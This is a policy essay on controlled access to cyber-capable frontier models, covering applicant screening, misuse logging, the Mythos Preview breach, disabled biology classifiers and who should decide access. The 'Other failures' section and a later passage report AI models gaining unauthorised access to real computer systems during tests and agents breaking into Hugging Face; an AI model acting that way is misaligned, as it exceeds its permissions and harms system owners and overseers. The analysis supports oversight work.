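For each request, the servers look up the account's tier and apply the matching safeguards. Requests from a vetted security-testing firm might skip the cyber filters but still pass through the biology filters. A filter can recognise a dangerous request, but it can't determine whether a hospital has agreed to a test attack on its network. Because an authorised tester and a criminal may type the same words, the developer has to vet the firm before giving it this access.

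The servers also log requests and answers, but the log doesn't cover what happens outside the model, such as a tester using an exploit on a second target without permission. And if the developer keeps logs for only 30 days, they never contain more than a third of an attacker's work when it is spread evenly over 90 days.

Automated systems and sometimes staff review the usage logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they may need to look at many interactions together to recognise serious misuse. For example, one account might ask for a map of a company's network, and another might ask a week later for a program that copies files. Each request is ordinary work for a security firm. A reviewer who connects the two accounts may recognise an attempt to steal data, but can't do so if the second request went to a rival's model.

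Suspending access is technically quick, but the developer has to decide how many accounts to suspend. If one account looks suspicious at a firm with 40 testers, disabling only that account may leave accomplices at work, while disabling all 40 could interrupt the firm as it helps a hospital respond to a network break-in. A suspended firm can also apply again under a new name, so the developer depends on its identity check to recognise the firm.

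### Screening 10,000 applicants

Suppose that 10,000 organisations apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. If the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, it would refuse about 500 honest organisations and approve one malicious one, which later steps would have to catch.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 9,990 |
| Refused | 9 | About 500 |
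| Admitted | 1 | About 9,490 |

Although the check is quite accurate, more than 98% of the applicants it refuses are honest. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and there is a strong case for allowing appeals. If each appeal were a second, independent check of the same quality, appeals would admit about 475 of the 500 honest applicants and about one of the nine malicious ones, raising the number of attackers with access from one to about two. A developer could limit the damage by starting applicants who win an appeal on a lower tier of access.

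Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which also gives attackers more chances. If every attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts, or about six weeks. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer who has the earlier application will be harder to fool, while the attacker may learn from each refusal. Telling applicants which document was missing is therefore safer than telling them which detail looked suspicious.

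One attacker has also passed the check, so the developer has to keep monitoring the organisations it admits. Suppose that each month the monitoring flags 1% of honest organisations and has an 80% chance of flagging the attacker. It would flag about 95 honest organisations a month, so fewer than one flag in 100 would point to the attacker. Automatic suspension would therefore cut off about 95 defenders a month. The developer would do better to keep each flagged account open, with its cyber safeguards restored, while a person reviews it.

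The example's result depends on the number of malicious applicants, which nobody knows. If there were 100 instead of 10, the same check would admit 10 attackers. The example also leaves out honest organisations whose credentials are later stolen. Better screening can't prevent these thefts, but monitoring can detect them.

### The breach of Mythos Preview

The private forum group that gained access to Mythos Preview on its launch day in April 2026 had not gone through any such screening. It had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the breach on 21 April, based on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen.

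Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The vendor was one of the firms that help Anthropic develop its models, so stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have prevented the breach.

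*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that information from an earlier leak at another company helped the group find the model. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

In August, Anthropic described what was probably the same incident in its Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not connect the contractors with the forum group, but the month, the model and the type of supplier match in both accounts.

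The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

Anthropic was therefore quick to suspend access but slow to detect the misuse. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, states that the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but given the slow detection in this case, Anthropic may have missed other misuse.

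David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. This suggests that the earlier leak calculation, which counted organisations, should also consider how many people have access at each one. Lindner also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but that is a guess.

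### Eleven months without filters

The vendor platforms also had a second, much longer problem in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of their traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Around 50,000 people used the platforms in that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

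After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence that little harm resulted, though its strength depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests. Anthropic could run the search only because it still had the raw transcripts. If it had deleted everything after 30 days, it would have lost about ten of the eleven months of transcripts.

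Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". This revision concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

### Other failures

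Even an honest recipient can lose control of a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards and were mistakenly left connected to the internet in an outside company's environment. In a separate test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Checking a tester's identity does not reduce this risk, so the developer also has to limit which systems the model can reach.

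These incidents also show how late a review can come. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

Intruders also target developers. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that an intruder had entered its systems through another company's business software, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said the intruder had reached only a limited area of its sales, personnel and IT systems, not users' messages, source code or model weights. It cut off the access and disabled the software the same day.

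Resale is harder to recognise because the account is genuine. An approved firm can pass on requests from customers whom the developer has never vetted. The developer may notice if a firm of 40 testers suddenly sends as many requests as a firm of 400, or works on far more networks than its contracts would cover. But resale to two or three similar companies may look like ordinary growth in the firm's own business. A cap on accounts, such as the 75-user limit in Anthropic's Red Team Access, limits the volume but does not identify who is behind each account.

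Copying a model's abilities from its answers poses a similar problem. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for this on Fable 5, but a customer who tests a product with thousands of questions can produce traffic much like that of someone copying the model. Someone copying the model can also spread the questions over several accounts. Answers from a tier with fewer safeguards are probably more useful for copying, because they include work that the public version would refuse to do.

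### Nationality inside a multinational company

The June export order, whose legal basis was doubtful, required Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its models. To apply such a rule, a bank with security teams in New York, London and Bangalore would have to restrict access by each employee's nationality.

The bank's requests carry a credential, which normally contains no information about citizenship. Blocking requests from abroad would not solve this, because it would stop an American in the London office and let through a British colleague in New York. The bank would have to give a list of eligible employees to the model's developer or to a system that controls access. Under the order, US permanent residents could also use the models, so the list would have to record immigration status, which can change.

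Many requests also come from automated programs rather than a particular person. A program may scan the bank's code every night with one API key and put the results in a shared queue, where engineers in all three cities read them. The bank could limit who runs the program, but the engineer in Bangalore who maintains the code still has to read about a flaw to fix it. Withholding the results from that engineer would satisfy the strictest reading of the rule but leave the flaw unfixed.

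The Commerce Department's exemption of 26 June avoided the difficulty by covering the foreign employees of the organisations it listed. A rule based on organisations is easier to apply, but the government must then rely on each organisation to choose its users well.

### Four forms of supply

How much a developer can enforce depends on where the model runs.

| Form of supply | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
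|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Accounts and, unless it has agreed not to keep them, requests and answers | Any further use, immediately |
| A cloud provider's service | Depends on its agreement with the provider | Further use, with the provider's cooperation |
| A secured government facility | Mostly what the government reports | New versions; use of the existing copy only if the government cooperates |
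| Transferred weights | Nothing | Nothing directly; it can only sue |

A cloud provider adds its own security staff but also another set of accounts. If a partner has access by two routes, the developer has to close both to end that access.

The developer loses much more control when a copy of the weights leaves its own and its cloud provider's servers. A secured government facility may keep its machines off the internet, which protects the weights from most outside thieves but also prevents the developer from monitoring how officials use the model. The government can keep detailed logs, as the unpublished White House framework reportedly requires during its reviews, but those logs belong to the government. Transferred weights are as hard to control as published ones, although fewer people have them at first.

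The ranking is based on how much control the developer keeps, not on overall security. A well-run government facility may protect weights from hackers better than the developer does. Arrangements that leave the developer with less control also give the recipient more confidentiality.

### What the logs reveal about the customer

Usage logs could expose any partner's unpatched flaws, not only those of EU institutions. In June, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reported that Mythos had found flaws in secret government networks, although it was unclear whether anyone could exploit them immediately. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him the model broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours during an authorised test. Warner's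 account is second-hand, and the NSA has made no official statement. A detailed log of such a test would still be valuable to any foreign spy service.

If the developer keeps the log, its staff may be able to read it, a thief may be able to steal it, and the developer's government may demand it. A European bank using an American developer's model therefore has to consider whether an American agency could learn of a weakness in the bank's systems before the bank has fixed it, and whether the agency would tell anyone.

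Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 30-day retention also applied to business customers of Fable 5. Many companies, particularly in regulated industries, struggled to accept this. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that look for misuse across many interactions without showing the content to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a test of its version with early customers in August.

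| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls |
| Who looks for misuse | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only its category and severity |
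| Who can read the flagged content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, unless the customer shares it |

Anthropic's system should work well against a stolen credential or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to stop both. It protects much less against a malicious customer, which would receive the warnings about its own conduct. The customer also has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank can do that, but a small water company may have nobody to read the alerts.

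OpenAI receives enough information to decide whether to restrict a customer's account, so it can act against a malicious one, but it can't check whether an alert is correct. In the screening example, more than 99 of every 100 flagged organisations were honest. A wrongly flagged customer could appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant logs, but the customer may have wanted to keep those logs private. An independent reviewer whom both sides trust could read them instead, though neither company's announcement provides for one.

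Until its system is ready, Anthropic will store no data for eligible customers of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it can't detect misuse spread over many sessions unless someone keeps the data, so for these customers it has to rely mainly on checks of individual requests.

### States that nobody can inspect

Several of the steps stop working when the recipient is an intelligence agency. The developer can easily confirm who the agency is, but may have no court that will enforce the contract. The agency decides which of its employees use the credentials, and secrecy laws may prevent it from explaining a suspicious request. If the model runs in the agency's own facility, the developer can't review the logs or suspend access without the agency's help.

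The developer then has to rely on what it decides before delivery. It can keep the model on its own servers, limit the agency's access to a few weeks, or supply a version trained to be less useful for attacks. It can also ask for results that outsiders can check. For example, if an agency promises to report the software flaws it finds, software maintainers can confirm how many reports they received, but not how many flaws the agency kept to itself.

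Some government bodies are more open than others. UK AISI disclosed the incident in its own Mythos 5 test on 4 August, although the incident reflected badly on its precautions. A secret agency has fewer reasons to disclose a similar failure, and the law may prevent it from doing so.

A foreign agency also has good reason to refuse the hosted version. Its requests would reveal its country's weaknesses, or its targets, to an American company and possibly to the US government. Running the weights in its own facility would be safer for the agency. An American developer can refuse to supply the model in that form, but the agency may then choose an open-weight model.

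## Who should decide who gets access?

Even with published criteria and technical controls, someone must decide on each applicant. Suppose the dispute of April 2026 recurs. A developer with 50 partners wants to admit 70 more organisations, and officials object that some may leak access and that the government needs the computing power for its own use.

It matters who decides because a developer and an official may weigh different things, as some invented figures show. In the earlier illustration, going from 50 recipients to 120 raises the chance of at least one leak from 39% to 70%. Suppose the 70 newcomers would pay the developer $70 million and prevent $200 million of damage by fixing flaws. If a leak would cost the public $500 million, the extra risk costs about $150 million on average, so admitting them is worthwhile. If a leak would cost $1 billion, the extra risk costs about $300 million,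 and admitting them is not worthwhile. A developer that counts only its revenue would admit them in both cases, while an official who counts only the damage from leaks would refuse them in both.

Real developers and officials are less single-minded, but they have incentives to act in these ways. The developer earns money from each customer and would pay for little of the damage. The public would blame officials for a leak, but probably not for an attack that an excluded hospital could have prevented with access.

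The table compares five possible decision-makers. The entries are judgements, and no body of the kind described in the last two rows yet has power over access.

| Decider | Knows most about | Conflict of interest | Speed | Answers to | Appeal after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and how customers use it | Sells to the applicants | Days | Its owners | None promised |
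| White House | The government's needs | Can favour allies; its agencies want the model | Hours or days | Voters | None under the June order |
| Security agency | Attackers | Wants the model for its own work | Days or weeks | The president, and Congress mostly in secret | None in public |
| Independent technical regulator | Testing and applicants' records | Small, if nobody it regulates controls it | Weeks | The legislature and courts | Yes, if the law provides one |
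| International or allied body | Needs in several countries | Each member favours its own companies | Months | Member governments | Only if members create one |

### The developer

Sam Altman's objection to "the government picking the customers", which TechCentral reported, is the best-known argument for letting developers decide who gets access. He accepted safety testing, which is different because a test result applies to a model whoever buys it, while an official who picks customers can reward one company and punish its competitor.

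OpenAI accepted some role for government. It said in June that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". By August it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But the company would still choose its customers once a model had passed.

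That works for a model that is safe for everyone or for nobody, but the danger of Mythos 5 depends on who uses it. Officials can't judge whether releasing such a model is safe without looking at the recipients, so it is hard to allow them the testing Altman accepts while denying them any say over customers.

If a developer decided the dispute alone, it would admit the 70 within days. It probably wouldn't know if a foreign spy service had already broken into one of them, and it would have a financial reason not to investigate thoroughly. Altman's complaint also applies to his own company. If officials don't pick the customers, OpenAI does, and an organisation it turns away has no independent body to complain to.

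### The White House

Officials argue that they can't leave national security to AI companies. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said the government was "not just going to sit around and wait for the companies" to report on their own safety work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He was talking about independent checks on companies' safety claims, but the argument could also apply to deciding who gets access. A company can't see most foreign intelligence, and it wouldn't suffer most of the harm if attackers used its model against a power grid, which voters expect the government to defend.

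The White House can also act faster than anyone except the developer. But in this dispute, the officials who object to giving the 70 organisations access would be ruling on their own objection. They could cite security as the reason for refusing when they mainly wanted the computing power, and nobody outside would know. Voters can remove a president over a bad refusal only if they hear about it.

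Civil-liberties groups fear this combination of power and secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also sees no way to obtain the benchmark or its results through freedom-of-information requests. She and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warn that the administration could use the order to favour some companies over others.

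The Super Intelligence Force would be a poor choice to take over the decision. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), and has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which Anthropic has fought in court. If the Force chose recipients, he would help decide who could be Anthropic's customer.

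Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Michael and the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He fears this will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But so far Kupor has talked about outside auditors and existing liability law, not about choosing customers.

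### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA knows far more than any developer about who is attacking whom, which is the best argument for its role in deciding which models count as covered. But it also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was seeking "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The agency's talks about access covered both testing models under the June order and acquiring them for its own work. A separate national-security directive from June requires defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly.

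The NSA wants AI to help its analysts search very large collections of data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*), but it can lose access like any other customer. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

This double role gives the agency reasons to set a low threshold and keep the list of recipients short. A lower threshold gives the government early access to more models. Each new recipient competes with the agency for computing power, and recipients repair flaws that the agency might have wanted to exploit for spying. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on these incentives, and developers can leave the arrangement if it asks for too much. But because the benchmark is classified, outsiders couldn't tell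 if the agency had acted on them.

Hickok accepts that the secrecy has a legitimate purpose. A published benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not hiding the reasons for refusing a particular water company access.

In the dispute over the 70 organisations, the NSA would probably be the best judge of security. It might know that hostile states had broken into three of them, and clear the other 67. It wouldn't tell the three why it refused them. If it had instead refused one because of an outdated ownership record, that company couldn't correct the mistake.

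The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes that federally sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before cleared agencies make the final decision. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

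Published criteria would end the secrecy about what applicants must prove. Outside assessors would only partly address the NSA's conflict of interest. They don't depend on developers' money, but the Defense Department would designate them, and they already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. A laboratory that relies on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

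### An independent technical regulator

A regulator that sells no products and runs no intelligence operations could weigh the benefits of access against the risk of leaks without gaining from either decision. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The AP article compares AI with cars, for which US government researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national safety standards.

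In the dispute, such a regulator could separate the two objections by checking each organisation's security against published criteria and leaving the shortage of computing power to the developer and its customers. If each check took two working days, ten reviewers could finish the 70 in about three weeks. An organisation that failed would get written reasons and could appeal. The regulator would still need intelligence about attackers, so it would have to employ people with security clearances and persuade the NSA to share what it knew.

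CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to this regulator, and it has technical experience. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. But it has no legal power over releases, and its $10 million budget is small for testing every new frontier model.

Vetting recipients would take far fewer resources than testing models. Glasswing and Fairwind had about 850 partners between them. At two working days each, vetting them all would take about eight people one year. CAISSI could probably afford that, so money is not the main obstacle to giving it this task.

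CAISSI's independence is a bigger problem. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director while also running the office above CAISSI, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported. According to Hickok, news reports in June, days after Trump signed the order, said the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing its assessments. By August, members of Congress were asking why the assessments had stopped.

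In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described this arrangement anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Some people see an advantage in the arrangement, because closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But that closeness would also make it harder for the centre to contradict the White House in a dispute like the one over the 70 organisations.

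Private evaluators could do some of the work instead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In November, Amodei also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Private evaluators would ease the shortage of government testers. But under current voluntary arrangements, companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. An evaluator who wants another contract also has a reason to approve the 70 customers.

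### Allies and international institutions

The decision-makers described so far are all American, but a leaked model or an unpatched flaw can harm people anywhere. Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

One alternative is an allied public-private partnership, with developers, infrastructure operators and several countries' cyber agencies on one board. It could vet an organisation once, and all the participating developers could accept the result. A Norwegian grid operator would then apply to a body in which its own government had a vote. This would give allies a say in decisions that affect them, but members would bargain over places. In the dispute, European members might accept the 70 organisations only if a fixed share were European, even if organisations elsewhere needed the model more. The developers on the board would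 also still help choose their own customers.

The United States and its allies have made joint decisions of this kind before. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated controls on exports to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom, which had to approve exceptions unanimously. Under that rule, the American officials who object to the 70 could block them without any other country's support. Majority voting would prevent this, but the United States might then refuse to join or return to its own export controls.

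A global institution modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could include China and Russia. More countries would accept its decisions as legitimate, but its members would include states whose hackers the head start is meant to protect against. It would therefore be poorly suited to choosing who gets a hacking tool, but it could work on methods for testing models, as the network that UK AISI coordinates already does, or warn all countries about a new danger.

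Both kinds of body would be slow, given that ENISA needed five months to negotiate access just for itself. International organisations are also usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a company that was refused access would depend on whatever appeals process the members had created.

### Sign-off by early users

*Proposal*, a 2026 forum post that outlines a "Glasswing Standard", would give early recipients a say in whether a model is released. Developers and the government would agree on a standard group of organisations that get each new model early. Each organisation would regularly report whether it considered the model safe to release, using its own definition of "safe". These reports would be advisory at first. Over several releases, the public would learn which organisations had judged well, and a later version could require a super-majority of early users to approve a release.

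The advisory version would be a simple way to reduce some of the secrecy, because people other than the vendor would publish their findings. The binding version would create a new conflict of interest, because early users benefit from their lead and have a reason to prolong it. If a release needed approval from two-thirds of 50 partners, 17 of them could block it. Asking the same partners to rule on the 70 newcomers would be worse, since security companies would be voting on whether to admit their competitors.

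A commenter on the post objects that any such group will consist of already powerful organisations and those they vouch for. The commenter argues that nobody can reliably recognise good intentions, and that skilled attackers will work hard to pass the checks while busy defenders won't bother. The post's author replies that developers can monitor a few dozen organisations much more easily than the whole public, that a lead of two or three months is small, and that membership could rotate.

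The reply about monitoring is convincing for hosted models. The reply about rotation is weaker because the places would rotate among similar organisations, as the commenter points out. Two or three months is also a large part of the time before a better model arrives. For example, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5.

### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals from 2026 would replace informal pressure with legal power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. The July version of Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee outside verifiers, according to her office's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

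In November two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The proposal closest to full licensing is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. It borrows from how the US licenses national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate. Smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, which would manage federal testing and be funded by charter fees. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and companies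 would have to renew their charters every ten years.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Failure it cures | Failure it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Officials can restrict a model without a hearing | The government can't act against smaller dangers |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An under secretary, with licensed verifiers | Developers judge their own safety work | The Commerce Secretary controls the regulator |
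| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal officials, under emergency powers with due process | No clear legal power to stop a dangerous model | Officials may stretch the meaning of an emergency |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress and a new authority | Testing depends on voluntary cooperation and a small budget | Politicians can put pressure on a company that needs its charter renewed |

These proposals mostly concern whether a developer may release a model, not which organisations may use a restricted one, but they would still affect the dispute over the 70. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a judge in Washington, D.C., that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's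 control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The leak in the earlier illustration would cost at most $1 billion, so the developer would win in court even in the case where admitting the 70 did more harm than good.

A judge would have been a useful check on the June 2026 export order, and officials would have had to produce their evidence. But the high threshold suits Anthropic, which wrote the draft and would be one of the companies it governs.

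The FRONTIER Act would not create an independent regulator in the usual sense. As the LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill also leaves out CAISI, which an earlier draft put in charge. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep a testing centre but also let the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoint its director. Under either text, a Secretary who had already taken a side in one dispute could choose the person who settles the next. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary in 2026, sent Anthropic the export order.

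Formal independence is also of little use without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory before release but let the developer release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. A government could then weaken the rule by underfunding CAISI. Charter fees like those in Jayapal's framework would make this harder, though an authority funded by fees has a reason to keep the companies that pay them in business.

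None of this is likely to become law quickly. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

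In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that a strong bill would struggle to win a majority that large, but sees signs that narrower measures such as incident reporting and "kill switches" could. Congress may therefore give officials the power to shut down a dangerous model well before it creates a body to decide who gets access to one.

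## What is left uncovered when companies decide voluntarily?

Until Congress passes a law, controlled release in the United States depends mostly on what developers agree to do. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out in June that the administration relies on their cooperation and sets no formal requirements. The voluntary approach made it possible to get models to defenders within days, but it leaves several gaps that one careful developer can't close alone.

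### Promises that a company can change

A developer can decline to join the White House framework, or join and later leave. It can also rewrite its own rules. Since 2023, Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

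The usual defence of such a change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one carries on. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months after dropping the pledge. But the new policy makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its competitors, so a hospital waiting for patches can't tell how long that restraint will last.

### Rivals and open models

A restriction protects the public only until another developer releases a comparable model. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. If five developers can build such a model and each independently has an 80% chance of restricting it, the chance that all five restrict it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. In practice, developers watch each other, so one release may lead to several more.

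The White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The exclusion makes some sense for Chinese developers, who were never likely to join a voluntary American framework. China may restrict some of these models itself. Its government has sent officials to Chinese AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced ones, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The exclusion is harder to defend for American developers, who could let officials test a model before publishing its weights. Nolan reports that even companies working with open weights don't know whether they may submit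 one.

### Use before release

A developer can use a model for months before anyone outside the company gets it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Choosing recipients carefully could not have prevented this, because that model had no outside recipients.

The June order lets developers ask officials about models still under development, but the framework reportedly gives priority to versions that are nearly ready for launch. A company could therefore follow the framework in full and still use a dangerous model internally for months before showing it to the government.

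Developers can reply that they must use a model to find its faults, and that reporting every training version would overwhelm reviewers. A duty to report only models that pass a capability threshold would answer most of this objection. One leaked detail is that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the government's review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff and sees it as a partial remedy. It could also mean government employees, and in either case it would cover at most 30 days.

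### Refused applicants and unnamed recipients

A company can also lose access without any formal decision it could challenge. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic worked closely with the government on expanding access to Mythos and revoked a global telecom company's access without any threat of export controls. There may have been a good reason, but the White House order contains no appeal process and the developers' own programmes don't promise one.

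Developers need to act quickly when they suspect a customer, and a full explanation could help an attacker try again. These are good reasons to suspend access before reviewing the decision, but not to skip the review, especially since even a quite accurate screening check can refuse far more honest applicants than malicious ones.

Nobody has to report who received a model. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, said that if governments or selected organisations were using potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". A developer could publish totals by industry and country without naming anyone, and give the full list to a congressional committee in confidence. This would address the objection that a public list of recipients would tell thieves whose passwords to steal.

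### Should the framework stay secret?

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (the count is from Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

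Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government owes the public an account of its standards and procedures because it is gaining early access to very powerful technology and the power to deny it to the public. The letter adds that Congress needs the framework's text while it writes its own rules, but accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

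Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The request for the legal authority may prove the more useful part, because a memo explaining what officials think they can do to a developer that refuses would show how voluntary the framework is.

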